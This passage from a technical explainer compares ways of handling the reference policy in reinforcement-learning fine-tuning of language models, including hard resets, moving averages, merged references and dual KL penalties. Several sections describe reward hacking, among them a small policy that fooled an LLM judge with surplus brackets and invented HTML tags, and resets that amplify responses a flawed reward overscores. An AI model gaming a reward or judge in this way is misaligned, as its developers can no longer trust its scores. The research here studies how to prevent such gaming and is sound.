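The guarantee about rounds applies to any sequence of policies that meets the closeness condition. To show that an actual algorithm meets it, Huang and colleagues assume softmax-linear policies, in which the logit of a complete response is a weighted sum of fixed features and training changes only the weights. They also assume that the reward is bounded and is a weighted sum of the same features. A real network changes its features during training and produces a response token by token, and they list both differences as limits of the analysis.

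Under these assumptions, the number of gradient steps for a simplified PPO with resets and without clipping grows with 1/ε³, whereas REINFORCE can need a number exponential in 1/√ε. Leaving out the constants, 1/ε³ is smaller only when ε is below about 0.0035, so the comparison matters most when developers want very high accuracy. In an experiment that ran both methods with exact gradients on a modified version of the hard problem, the simplified PPO, with its reference reset every 100 steps, converged faster.

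The choice of reference depends most on the assumption that the reward is correct, because this theory defines an optimal response as the one that scores highest. Suppose that in the example above, the response with reward 1 is a confident error that the reward model scores too highly, and the near miss at 0.9 is the right answer. Coverage collapse would then hide the error, while resets would uncover and amplify it. The guarantee that training preserves the base model's ability to give top-scoring responses also applies to responses that exploit flaws in the reward.

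### Resets in a long reasoning run

Developers have a reason to train reasoning models for a long time, because a program can check millions of answers with little compute. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such run at NVIDIA. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from another model's outputs, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in math, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a modified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours.

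The penalty weight was 0.0001, so a reward difference of 1 changes the log-odds at the exact optimum by 10,000 nats, enough to overwhelm any preference of the reference. The reference could therefore influence the path of training but hardly where training would end if it converged. GRPO rescales rewards, so the 10,000 figure is rough, but this conclusion would hold even if the figure were far off. The team kept the penalty to preserve stability and entropy, meaning the variety of the model's outputs. Entropy dropped sharply early in training without the penalty and stayed higher with it.

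Even so, the team found that the penalty could dominate the loss as training went on and slow the policy's progress. One possible reason is that their estimate of the divergence includes the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, and can become very large for individual responses. To fix this, they reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy when validation scores fell or stopped improving. They also watched for sudden spikes in the divergence.

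They carried out the training in eight successive runs:

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, 8,000-token context | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly grew long as the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalized responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, then gains leveled off |
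| 6 and 7 | 32 samples per prompt instead of 16, two hard resets | Scores and response length rose again |
| 8 | 16,000-token context, back to 16 samples | Small gains on hard math, larger ones elsewhere |

When the team extended run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. The restart in run 2 is the clearest evidence for resets here because the other settings stayed the same, while in later runs the team often also changed the data, the reward or the number of samples. But the team's hard resets also reinitialized the optimizer, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Stale averages can destabilize training on their own, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the new reference.

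According to the paper's introduction, the final model beat the starting model by 14.7 percentage points on math, 13.9 on coding, 25.1 on science questions, 18.1 on instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some figures in the results section differ slightly, such as 15.7 for math. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often lost credit on easy problems by putting its answers in the wrong kind of marker. The validation set that guided the resets contained parts of the final benchmarks, which may have inflated the model's scores on them.

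The team measured divergence from the current reference and tested only the kinds of skill the reward covered. They reported no distance from the starting model and no tests of ordinary conversation or of whether the reasoning stayed easy to follow. The run is good evidence that a small model can keep improving on checkable tasks through several resets, but it doesn't show whether the model lost anything in other areas.

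### What DeepSeek, Kimi and others do

Other developers reset the reference much more often, or do without one. Huang and colleagues group DeepSeek's published procedures for its math model and R1 with methods that periodically reset the reference and add a KL penalty to a clipped objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, describes the original GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced, as penalizing distance from the initial policy. Both descriptions could be right if DeepSeek held the reference fixed within each stretch of training and replaced it between stretches, but the details are best checked against DeepSeek's own reports and code.

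Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 reset the reference as part of the loss, according to Huang and colleagues. The loss has no separate penalty. For each response sampled from the current reference π_t, training minimizes

( β · log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − ( r(x, y) − r̄(x) ) )²,

where r̄(x) is the average reward for that prompt. A response that scores above average thus gets a target for how much more likely it should become, and the target shrinks as β grows. After the round, the new policy becomes π_t.

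The average reward is not quite the right constant to subtract, so this loss has a slightly different optimum from the penalized objective. Huang and colleagues show that the difference adds a term that favors staying near the reference. If a model answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 1, then one exact round of the penalized objective raises accuracy to 64.4%, while the Kimi-style loss raises it to about 62.3%. Each round therefore changes the policy slightly less than the exponential formula predicts, but the changes still accumulate across rounds.

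Two similar squared-loss methods, A*-PO and SPO, keep the original reference in the ratio. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among recent models trained with no KL penalty, while Kimi K2 kept one. Removing the penalty and resetting its reference every iteration have similar long-run effects on drift from π_0, because neither keeps π_0 in the objective. They differ in how well each update behaves. Huang and colleagues argue that developers should treat each round as a real optimization problem and solve it fairly well under a strong penalty. Many current recipes instead take one to four gradient steps per batch with a weak penalty or none, so the theory describes a somewhat idealized version of what laboratories run.

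### A test against a known "true" reward

None of the evidence so far separates the reward that training optimizes from the quality that developers want. Ackermann and colleagues tested the two separately on a standard task, summarizing Reddit posts, using a large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in place of human judgment. This "gold" model labeled 278,496 pairs of summaries. They then trained a smaller "proxy" reward model on those labels and optimized policies against it. Because the gold model can score any summary, they could check whether the gold reward rose when the proxy reward did.

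One experiment compared GRPO with a fixed reference to GRPO with a reset every 200 gradient steps, tuning the KL penalty weight β separately for each. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the values tried ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The results are the share of test posts on which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary.

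| Model | SFT | Fixed reference | With resets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | +15.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | +7.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | +16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | −0.5 |

Resetting the reference helped three models by a wide margin and made no real difference in the fourth, which already had the strongest result with a fixed reference. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets beat a Pythia model nearly three times its size trained without them. Resetting the reference in DPO brought little benefit in the same experiments.

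Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. By the β/T rule, a run with resets should end where a run with a fixed reference and a smaller β would. But when Ackermann and colleagues lowered β for the fixed reference, no value matched the gold score that resets achieved. They also kept π_0 as the reference but cut the weight to β/i in round i, which gives each round the same exact optimum as the run with resets, provided that earlier rounds converged. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but still fell short of resets.

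The most informative result compares the proxy and gold rewards of two models, one trained with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 and the other with resets at β = 0.3. After about 1,200 steps, when the two policies should be similar according to the algebra, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The two models had therefore learned to write different kinds of summary, and the one trained with resets wrote the better kind.

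### The flat-optimum explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the optimum that training finds. An optimum is sharp if small changes to the network's weights cause a large fall in reward, and flat if they don't. They argue that a good summary should still be fairly good after a slight change, so true quality varies smoothly. If the reward model gives very different scores to two nearly identical responses, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy at a sharp peak of the reward is therefore more likely to be exploiting an error.

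They turn this into a bound. Suppose that two similar responses never differ in true reward by more than a small d, and that a share P of the pairs a policy produces are similar responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. Then the reward model's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the best achievable loss by at least 2(σ(K) − σ(d))² · P. With d = 0.2, K = 2 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022 nats. This minimum is smaller for a policy that produces fewer such pairs.

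Training for many steps before resetting the reference seems to settle the policy into flatter regions. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gradient spiked after each reset and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had stabilized, the gradient, the measured sharpness, and the reward model's error on the policy's current outputs all shrank, so the next round began where the reward model was more accurate. This implies that developers should keep training for a while after the reward stops rising. Longer rounds did give better results, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute.

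The mathematical argument is less secure than the measurements. It assumes continuous, normally distributed outputs and a meaningful distance between responses, and language models have neither in any simple form. It also doesn't rule out optima that are flat but wrong, such as a broad preference for long or confident answers. The paper acknowledges that a falling gradient could then mislead a developer monitoring it. Repeated resets amplify systematic biases like these the most.

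The paper suggests that the β/i schedule fell short because a weaker penalty toward π_0 does not hold the policy in the good region that the previous round found, while a penalty toward the latest reference does. Coverage collapse could also contribute to the gap between methods, but it would mainly explain a faster rise in the proxy reward, and it doesn't explain why the gold reward differed when the proxy reward was about the same.

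### Whether resets invite overoptimization

The advantage of resets mostly disappeared on a more open-ended task. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the comparison on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano both to provide preferences and to judge the results.

| Model | No penalty | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% |
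| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% |

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they ran the whole pipeline three times, with a new SFT model and a new reward model each time. The fixed reference won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons, and resets won 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. The averages are almost equal, at 30.4% and 30.6%. Resets did better only in the last run, which had the most accurate reward model. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect if resets help when the reward model is accurate and give training more room to exploit it when it is not.

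Gradient regularization, which penalizes the size of the gradient directly to favor flat optima, did better than either choice of reference in most of these comparisons. It used no KL penalty and won 59.2% of comparisons with the 3-billion-parameter model. That supports the paper's explanation for the summarization results, but it also means that resets are an indirect way to get the benefit.

Experiments on GSM8K show how badly training can go without an effective restraint. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy. When a program checked the answers, the model reached 72.9% without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy and 72.4% with one. When another small language model judged the answers instead, accuracy rose to 55.5% with the penalty but fell to 1.9% without it. In a similar run with a smaller policy, the model had learned to fool the judge with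 surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. None of these runs used resets, but a long series of resets approaches training without a penalty, so the results indicate where such a series could end if the judge is weak.

The favorable summarization result doesn't contradict this, because the runs were short. They lasted 1,500 steps with a reset every 200, which allows seven full rounds. Starting from β = 0.3, the β/T rule gives an equivalent fixed weight of about 0.043, inside the range that Ackermann and colleagues also tried with a fixed reference. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate total amount of optimization works better in several strongly penalized rounds than in one weakly penalized round. It provides no evidence about fifty rounds, where the equivalent weight would be 0.006. The gold reward is also a model rather than people's judgment, so gains from any bias it shares with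 the proxy reward would count as real improvement.

### Conditions that favor each choice

The choice should depend mostly on how reliable the reward is. Resets make sense when a program checks the result and passing the check is close to what the developer wants, as with a math answer or a thorough set of tests. The main risk then is that training stalls before it finds good solutions, and coverage collapse is a reason to expect this with a fixed reference. If a learned reward model or an AI judge supplies the score, a fixed reference is the safer default, unless the team collects new comparisons on the latest policy and checks that the reward model still predicts them.

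Developers can estimate in advance roughly how many rounds of training with resets they can run. They first run short experiments with a fixed reference to find the lowest β at which independent measures of quality still hold up, then divide the β planned for each round by that value. If quality holds down to 0.03 and each round uses 0.3, the limit is about ten rounds. Ackermann and colleagues' results suggest that runs with resets may do better than this estimate, but errors that accumulate in imperfect rounds can make them do worse. The estimate also assumes that the reward stays the same and that developers train each round nearly to its optimum, so a recipe that takes a few gradient steps per round will allow more rounds.

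The choice also depends on what the developer needs the reference to protect. NVIDIA's team wanted stable updates and varied outputs, and a recent copy of the policy can supply both. A developer who relies on the reference to keep reasoning readable, or to preserve habits that no reward measures, needs a reference that still has those properties after many rounds. This is a reason to keep π_0, but only with a penalty large enough to matter. If the rewards are on the same scale, a run that never resets but uses β = 0.0001 is tied to its starting model far more loosely than a run of five rounds at β = 0.3.

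## Choosing something between a fixed reference and a full reset

Developers can also move the reference part of the way toward the policy, build it from several earlier models, or penalize distance from two models at once. Most published designs are meant to keep training stable and achieve high scores, and only some limit how far the policy can end up from π_0.

### Soft updates in preference training

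A soft update mixes some of the policy's weights, θ, into the reference's weights, θ_ref:

θ_ref ← d · θ_ref + (1 − d) · θ.

The decay d is the share of the old reference that each update keeps. With d = 1 the reference never moves, and with d = 0 every update is a hard reset. Repeated updates make θ_ref an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past weights. Some papers report 1 − d instead, but the values below are for d.

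*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) adds reference updates to DPO and calls the result TR-DPO, because it resembles trust-region optimization. The soft variant updates the reference after every gradient step, and the hard variant copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. The preference pairs stay the same.

In DPO, let m be β times the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, relative to the reference. The pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.05 at m = 3. The curvature of the loss shrinks too. During DPO, the probabilities of both responses usually fall, and other text, often unlike anything in the dataset, becomes more likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that training has trouble reversing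 this once the loss has flattened. Updating the reference brings m back toward zero and restores the curvature. In their toy problem, run with 100 random seeds, DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the dataset, while both variants of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model at β = 0.05 and had GPT-4 compare its responses with plain DPO's on 500 test prompts. The conference version of the paper (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for many update speeds. The table shows how often TR-DPO won and lost, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

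| Reference update | Dialogue: wins / losses | Reddit summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, d = 0.9 | 40.0% / 37.8% | 41.2% / 48.6% |
| Soft, d = 0.4 | 42.4% / 32.4% | 46.6% / 41.2% |
| Soft, d = 0.2 | 39.2% / 41.6% | 19.0% / 75.4% |
| Hard, every 64 steps | 29.6% / 51.0% | 30.4% / 59.6% |
| Hard, every 512 steps | 41.8% / 34.2% | 47.4% / 42.0% |

Updating the reference too fast was worse than never updating it, and the best speed varied between settings. The runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model used d = 0.2 and τ = 32, which had either done badly on Pythia or were faster than anything that had worked there. Yet the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard ones. On a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, both variants lost slightly more often than they won on the Reddit task. A developer therefore has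 to tune the speed for each run.

At d = 0.4 the reference stays very close to the policy, trailing it by about two-thirds of a gradient step if the policy moves steadily. As a result, m stays near zero and every pair keeps affecting the update at about half strength. This is close to DPO without its weighting of examples, which Rafailov and colleagues found could ruin a model. The good scores at d = 0.4 and the collapse on Reddit summaries at d = 0.2 suggest that there is little room for error in choosing d.

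TR-DPO also tends to end further from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and measured its divergence from the SFT model. GPT-4 then scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO and TR-DPO did about equally well at small divergences. At larger ones, DPO's scores fell, while TR-DPO's kept rising for longer and reached a higher peak. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the SFT model is beneficial if it improves the scores. The result shows that the same divergence in nats can affect answer quality very differently. But it covers only qualities that GPT-4 graded, so someone who relies on π_0 for ungraded properties would need other evidence.

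### Moving averages in online training

In online training the policy generates new responses as it learns, and the reference can follow it in the same way. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) starts from best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This works well but takes N times as much computation per answer, so the method trains the policy to produce such responses from a single sample. The paper shows that best-of-N sampling is an exponential reweighting of the reference, with β = 1/(N − 1). The reward used in this reweighting is, apart from a small correction, the logarithm of the share of the reference's responses that score no higher than the given response.

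The practical algorithm, J-BOND, uses N = 2 and samples from a moving reference. Taking the best of two responses from a policy that already gives best-of-two responses is the same as taking the best of four from the original policy. M exact rounds with hard resets are therefore equivalent to taking the best of 2^M responses from the original, or 1,024 responses after ten rounds and about a million after twenty.

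The distance from π_0 follows from this. If no two responses tie, the best-of-N distribution has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N nats from the model it samples. Each round of best-of-two therefore has a divergence of 0.19 nats from the previous policy, but the cumulative divergence from π_0 eventually grows by 0.69 nats per round and reaches 12.9 nats after twenty rounds. If the one-in-a-million exploit has the highest score, its probability rises to 0.1% after ten rounds and 65% after twenty. The size of its reward advantage doesn't matter, because best-of-N selection uses only the ranking.

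Sessa and colleagues compared an EMA reference (d = 0.98) with a hard reset every 50 steps on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The reward rose equally fast in both runs, but the EMA run diverged significantly less from the original model. In a separate test on Gemma 2B, adding a KL penalty toward the moving reference slowed the drift further and gave a higher reward for the same divergence.

J-BOND's divergence from π_0 rose linearly throughout training. The paper presents this as an advantage over a fixed reference, because developers don't have to choose a penalty weight in advance. The final distance from π_0 therefore also depends on when they stop training. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related models, so soft references have been part of released systems since 2024. The reward in these comparisons is the same score that training optimized, so a better trade-off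 between reward and divergence doesn't rule out overoptimization.

Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies (WARP), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses an EMA reference as one of three steps. Developers also train several policies separately and average their weights, then mix the result with the initial model to recover some of what training lost. This last step moves the policy back toward π_0, which an EMA reference alone does not do. WARP requires several training runs instead of one.

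Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, applied the EMA to GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven sets of questions. It reached 31.2% with a fixed reference and 34.8% with an EMA reference. Their full method, which also changes how training estimates the KL divergence, reached 42.3%, and most of the gain came from that change. WARP reached only 10.6%. Zhang and Ba attribute this to its penalty, which penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it and so becomes unwieldy in long responses. WARP was designed for training on human preferences, so this result is weak evidence of how it performs there.

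They also trained the small distilled reasoning model that NVIDIA's team had started from. Average accuracy on six sets of math problems rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and so did the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct. They credit the EMA for this improvement in one place and the combination of both changes in another. Without any KL penalty, training collapsed when they updated all the model's weights.

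### How far a moving average lets the policy go

The starting weights' share of an EMA shrinks by a factor of d with every update. With d = 0.99, it falls to 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, after 500 updates. That takes 500 steps if developers update the reference at every step, and 5,000 if they update it every ten steps, as Zhang and Ba recommend for d = 0.99. With an update at every step, reaching the same share takes about 250 steps with J-BOND's d = 0.98 and about six with TR-DPO's d = 0.4. A reference with almost none of π_0's weights left can do little to hold the policy near π_0, although a share of the weights isn't the same as a share of behavior.

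Zhang and Ba's analysis of stability shows more exactly what happens. Near the reference, KL divergence behaves like a quadratic function of the difference in weights, with some curvature λ in each direction. Let c be the learning rate times β times λ, let g be the distance that the reward alone would move the weights in one step, and let δ be the lag, the distance between policy and reference. If g and λ change slowly, the lag follows

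δ_(t+1) = (d − c) · δ_t + g.

The lag settles only if c < 1 + d for the direction with the largest curvature. When c is between d and 1 + d, the lag oscillates as it settles, and above 1 + d the oscillations grow until training fails. A large learning rate combined with a strong penalty can therefore destabilize a run, and a faster-moving reference makes the limit slightly stricter. The condition assumes an update after every step, so it applies only loosely to the schedule that Zhang and Ba recommend.

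The same equation gives the policy's speed. Once the lag has settled at g/(1 − d + c), the penalty cancels most of the reward's push, and the weights move at

g · (1 − d) / (1 − d + c)

per step. With a fixed reference, d is 1 and the speed is zero. With any smaller d, the policy keeps moving as long as the reward pushes in the same direction. Suppose c = 0.04. A fixed reference stops the policy after it has moved 25g. An EMA with d = 0.99 slows it to a fifth of its unpenalized speed, so it has moved about 216g after 1,000 steps and 2,016g after 10,000.

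Soft updates between rounds have the same effect on the exploit example. Suppose developers update the reference once after each exact round, with d = 0.9, and average log-probabilities instead of weights, which is nearly the same when the models are close. The reference then moves a tenth of the way toward the policy each time, and the exponent after T rounds is (1 + (T − 1)/10) · r/β. The exploit's probability is 2.2% after the first round, 55% after the fifth, and 99.8% after the eleventh. A hard reset reaches 99.8% after the second round, so the soft update gives developers nine more rounds to notice the exploit before it becomes that common.

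### Merging all the earlier rounds

An EMA gives old models exponentially less weight, but developers can choose the weights in other ways. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, keep the policy from every round and build each new reference by averaging the weights of all of them:

θ_ref = a_0 · θ_0 + a_1 · θ_1 + … + a_T · θ_T,

where the shares a_t are positive and add up to 1. They choose the shares by training them on preference pairs, so that the merged model gives preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, while the models themselves stay frozen. An additional term rewards a more even split. Without that term nearly all of the weight went to a single model.

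Fu and Xue tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds of DPO with β = 0.1 and 12,000 pairs. After each round, the policy generated new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. Fu and Xue then flipped a set share of the labels at random. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

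| Flipped labels | Latest policy as reference, round 2 | Latest policy as reference, round 3 | Merged reference, round 2 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, runs that used the latest policy as the reference got worse in the third round, while runs with a merged reference kept improving. At 50% and 70%, both got worse between the second and third rounds, which is unsurprising because labels carry no information at 50% and are mostly wrong at 70%. Merging the models in equal shares did worse than merging them in trained shares, scoring 63.7% in the third round with 10% flips.

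This is a small test, with one model, three rounds and one AI judge. Random flips are also an easier kind of error than a bias that all labelers have. Such a bias would affect the shares too, since training would favor whichever earlier policy had absorbed the most of it. Fu and Xue don't measure the distance from the SFT model. The SFT model's share is always positive, and the additional term discourages very uneven splits, but the method doesn't guarantee a minimum share.

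An equal average of all policies so far, including π_0, is easier to analyze. If developers average log-probabilities and every round is exact, the exponent after T rounds is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) · r/β. This sum grows without limit, but very slowly. After 50 rounds the exponent is 4.5 · r/β, compared with 50 · r/β for hard resets. The exploit with a reward advantage of 10 still reaches 77% in the second round. If its advantage is 1, it needs about 560,000 rounds to pass 50%, compared with 14 under hard resets. Averaging over the whole run therefore protects well against small, persistent errors but poorly against large ones.

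### Penalizing distance from two models at once

Developers who want both small steps and a lasting link to π_0 can write both into the objective. In round t + 1 the policy maximizes

E_π[r] − β_1 · KL(π, π_t) − β_2 · KL(π, π_0).

The penalty with weight β_1 limits each round's change, and the one with weight β_2 limits the total. Both KL divergences are averages under π, so the objective is the average of

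r + β_1 · log π_t + β_2 · log π_0 − (β_1 + β_2) · log π.

This is the usual objective with one penalty of weight β_1 + β_2, whose reference is a blend of the two models. With w = β_1/(β_1 + β_2), the solution is

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t^w · π_0^(1−w) · exp( r/(β_1 + β_2) ).

To find where repeated rounds lead, set π_(t+1) and π_t equal to the same policy π. Dividing both sides by π^w gives π^(1−w) ∝ π_0^(1−w) · exp( r/(β_1 + β_2) ). Since 1 − w equals β_2/(β_1 + β_2), raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − w) yields

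π ∝ π_0 · exp( r/β_2 ).

This is exactly the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty weight β_2, and it does not depend on β_1. Starting from π_0, the policy after t rounds is π_0 · exp( (1 − w^t) · r/β_2 ), rescaled, so the exponent approaches r/β_2 without overshooting it. The cumulative divergence therefore stays below Δr/β_2 after any number of rounds.

With β_1 = β_2 = 1, w is one half. The exploit's probability is 0.015% after the first round, 0.18% after the second, 0.63% after the third and 2.1% after the tenth. It then levels off at 2.2%.

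The second penalty also makes old mistakes fade. If the reward changes between rounds, the exponent is a weighted sum of the rewards so far, and each new round multiplies the weights of the earlier rewards by w. Suppose the exploit has reached 2.2% and a new reward model stops favoring it. Its probability falls to about 0.015% after one round and 0.001% after two, whereas after a hard reset it would stay at 2.2%. Training errors fade in the same way. The optimizer's error of 0.2 nats per round added up to 5 nats over 25 rounds with hard resets, but with the second penalty the total never exceeds 0.4 nats when w is one half.

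Adding β_1 leaves the endpoint the same as with a fixed reference, but it changes how training gets there. A weak penalty toward π_0 alone lets training lose its best responses early on, as in the earlier example of a best answer and a more common near miss. With exact rounds, β_1 = 1 and β_2 = 0.024, the best answer becomes steadily more common, overtakes the near miss after 24 rounds, and settles at about ten times the near miss's frequency. With hard resets alone, it overtakes the near miss after 18 rounds, and the ratio between them then grows without limit.

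*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses this update and sets the reward to the probability that a response beats one drawn from the current policy. The paper writes β as β_2 and 1/η as β_1. It cites a theorem that each exact round shrinks the KL divergence from the endpoint to the policy by at least a factor of w if β_1 · β_2 is at least 1. This holds even though the reward changes with the policy, and with both weights at 1, the remaining divergence at least halves every round.

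The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each. With penalties toward both π_0 and the previous policy, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.8% to 77.2% between the first and third rounds, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades out of ten, rose from 7.99 to 8.20. SPPO, a similar method with a penalty only toward the previous policy, fell from 75.4% to 74.9% on GSM8K and from 8.03 to 7.91 on MT-Bench. SPPO did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.9% against 79.3%. The GSM8K and MT-Bench trends are consistent with the link to π_0 preventing late decline, but the differences are small. The two methods also sample responses differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty toward π_0.

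Using both references requires only modest extra memory. Both are frozen during a round, so developers can score each sampled response under π_t and π_0 once and store the blend w · log π_t + (1 − w) · log π_0. For DPO, they can use this blend in place of log π_ref and set β to β_1 + β_2.

Developers can set β_2 to the lowest β that works in short runs with a fixed reference. If that is 0.03 and they want a total weight of 0.3 per round, β_1 is 0.27. After ten rounds, the policy corresponds to a fixed weight of about 0.046. That weight never drops below 0.03, so they don't need to limit the number of rounds, provided the rewards stay on the same scale. The fixed reference also brings back the problem NVIDIA's team had, where the penalty could dominate the loss. If β_2 is tiny, like their 0.0001, the bound Δr/β_2 is too large to be useful.

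### Capping the cumulative divergence

Under a penalty, the policy can still diverge further when the reward is larger. If a retrained reward model produces scores twice as large, the limit Δr/β_2 doubles. A cap instead sets a maximum, B, on total divergence from π_0. After each round, developers sample new responses from the policy and average log(π/π_0) over them. If the average exceeds B, they raise β_2 or return to an earlier checkpoint. They can keep resetting the per-round reference for stability, since the check uses π_0 only to score the samples.

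If the reward stays the same and every round is exact, hard resets move the policy along the family π_0 · exp(s · r) as s grows. The best policy within any divergence budget belongs to that family, so stopping when the divergence from π_0 reaches B gives the highest reward that the budget allows. If the reward changes between rounds, the policy also carries the effects of old rewards, which use up part of the budget.

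The budget has to be small to keep rare behavior rare. A budget of 0.2 nats allows a one-in-a-million behavior to rise to 2.2%, 1 nat allows 9.5%, and 5 nats allows 41%. Limiting only the average divergence over prompts is weaker still. Giving the exploit every time on a prompt takes 13.8 nats, so a policy with an average budget of 0.2 nats could do so on 1.4% of prompts and behave exactly like π_0 on the rest. A developer who worries about such cases needs to limit the divergence on each prompt, or at least check the prompts where it is largest.

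### Moving the policy itself back

All of these designs change the penalty for drifting. Elastic Reset, which Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the policy directly instead. Developers keep an EMA of the policy during training but don't use it as a reference. Every n steps, they replace the policy with the EMA, then set the EMA back to the initial model. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, Noukhovitch and colleagues reported higher reward with less drift than training with a KL penalty.

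The initial model's share in each cycle is d^n, so whether the method limits drift depends on both n and d. Suppose the reward moves the weights by the same amount in every step. With d = 0.99 and n = 100, the initial model's share is 37%, and the policy settles into a cycle where it is about 100 steps' worth of movement from π_0 just after each return and about 200 just before the next. With n = 500, the share is 0.7%, and the distance after each return levels off at about 61,000 steps' worth, a limit no real run would reach. Frequent returns also discard some of what training has learned, and limiting movement in the weights doesn't directly limit changes in behavior.

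The table compares the designs, with the fixed reference and the hard reset for contrast. The memory column counts frozen models in addition to the policy in training.

| Design | What it bounds | Memory cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Cumulative divergence, at Δr/β | π_0 | Reward, if β is large, or the best responses, if β is small |
| Hard reset | Divergence in each round | Latest reference | Any limit on the total that doesn't grow with the number of rounds |
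| Soft update (TR-DPO, J-BOND, EMA Policy Gradient) | Distance from a recent average | The average | A limit on the total, and some speed |
| WARP | Distance from a recent average, with a final step back toward π_0 | The average, and π_0 for the last step | The compute for several training runs |
| Merged reference (TPMM-DPO) | Distance from a mix of all rounds | The merged model, with every earlier policy in storage | A limit on the total, and time to train the shares |
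| Two penalties | Change per round, and cumulative divergence at Δr/β_2 | π_t and π_0, or one stored number per response | Reward beyond what β_2 allows |
| Cap on cumulative divergence | Average divergence, at B | Per-round reference, and π_0 for checks | All further gains that need more than B |
| Elastic Reset | Distance in weights, if returns are frequent | The average, with π_0 in storage | Part of the progress at each return |

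## Running repeated rounds of preference training

After a hard reset, π_0 is no longer in the objective, and people can influence the policy only through the labels, which are judgments of which responses are better. So the effect of resetting the reference every round depends heavily on who provides those labels.

### One round, step by step

Preference training in rounds repeats the same sequence.

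1. The developers sample responses from the current policy. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, draw 16 responses to each prompt. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead takes one response from each of two policies, which lets developers use one of them to explore less usual answers.
2. A labeler compares the responses. The labeler can be a person, a reward model, a checking program, another language model or the policy itself.
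3. The developers fit a reward model to the comparisons or build pairs of preferred and rejected responses for DPO. In the loop described in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), each round's comparisons join all the earlier ones, so old judgments keep counting.
4. They train the policy against the current reference. Chen and colleagues take 300 steps on 9,600 pairs.
5. They choose the weights from which the next round will start, and the reference for it.

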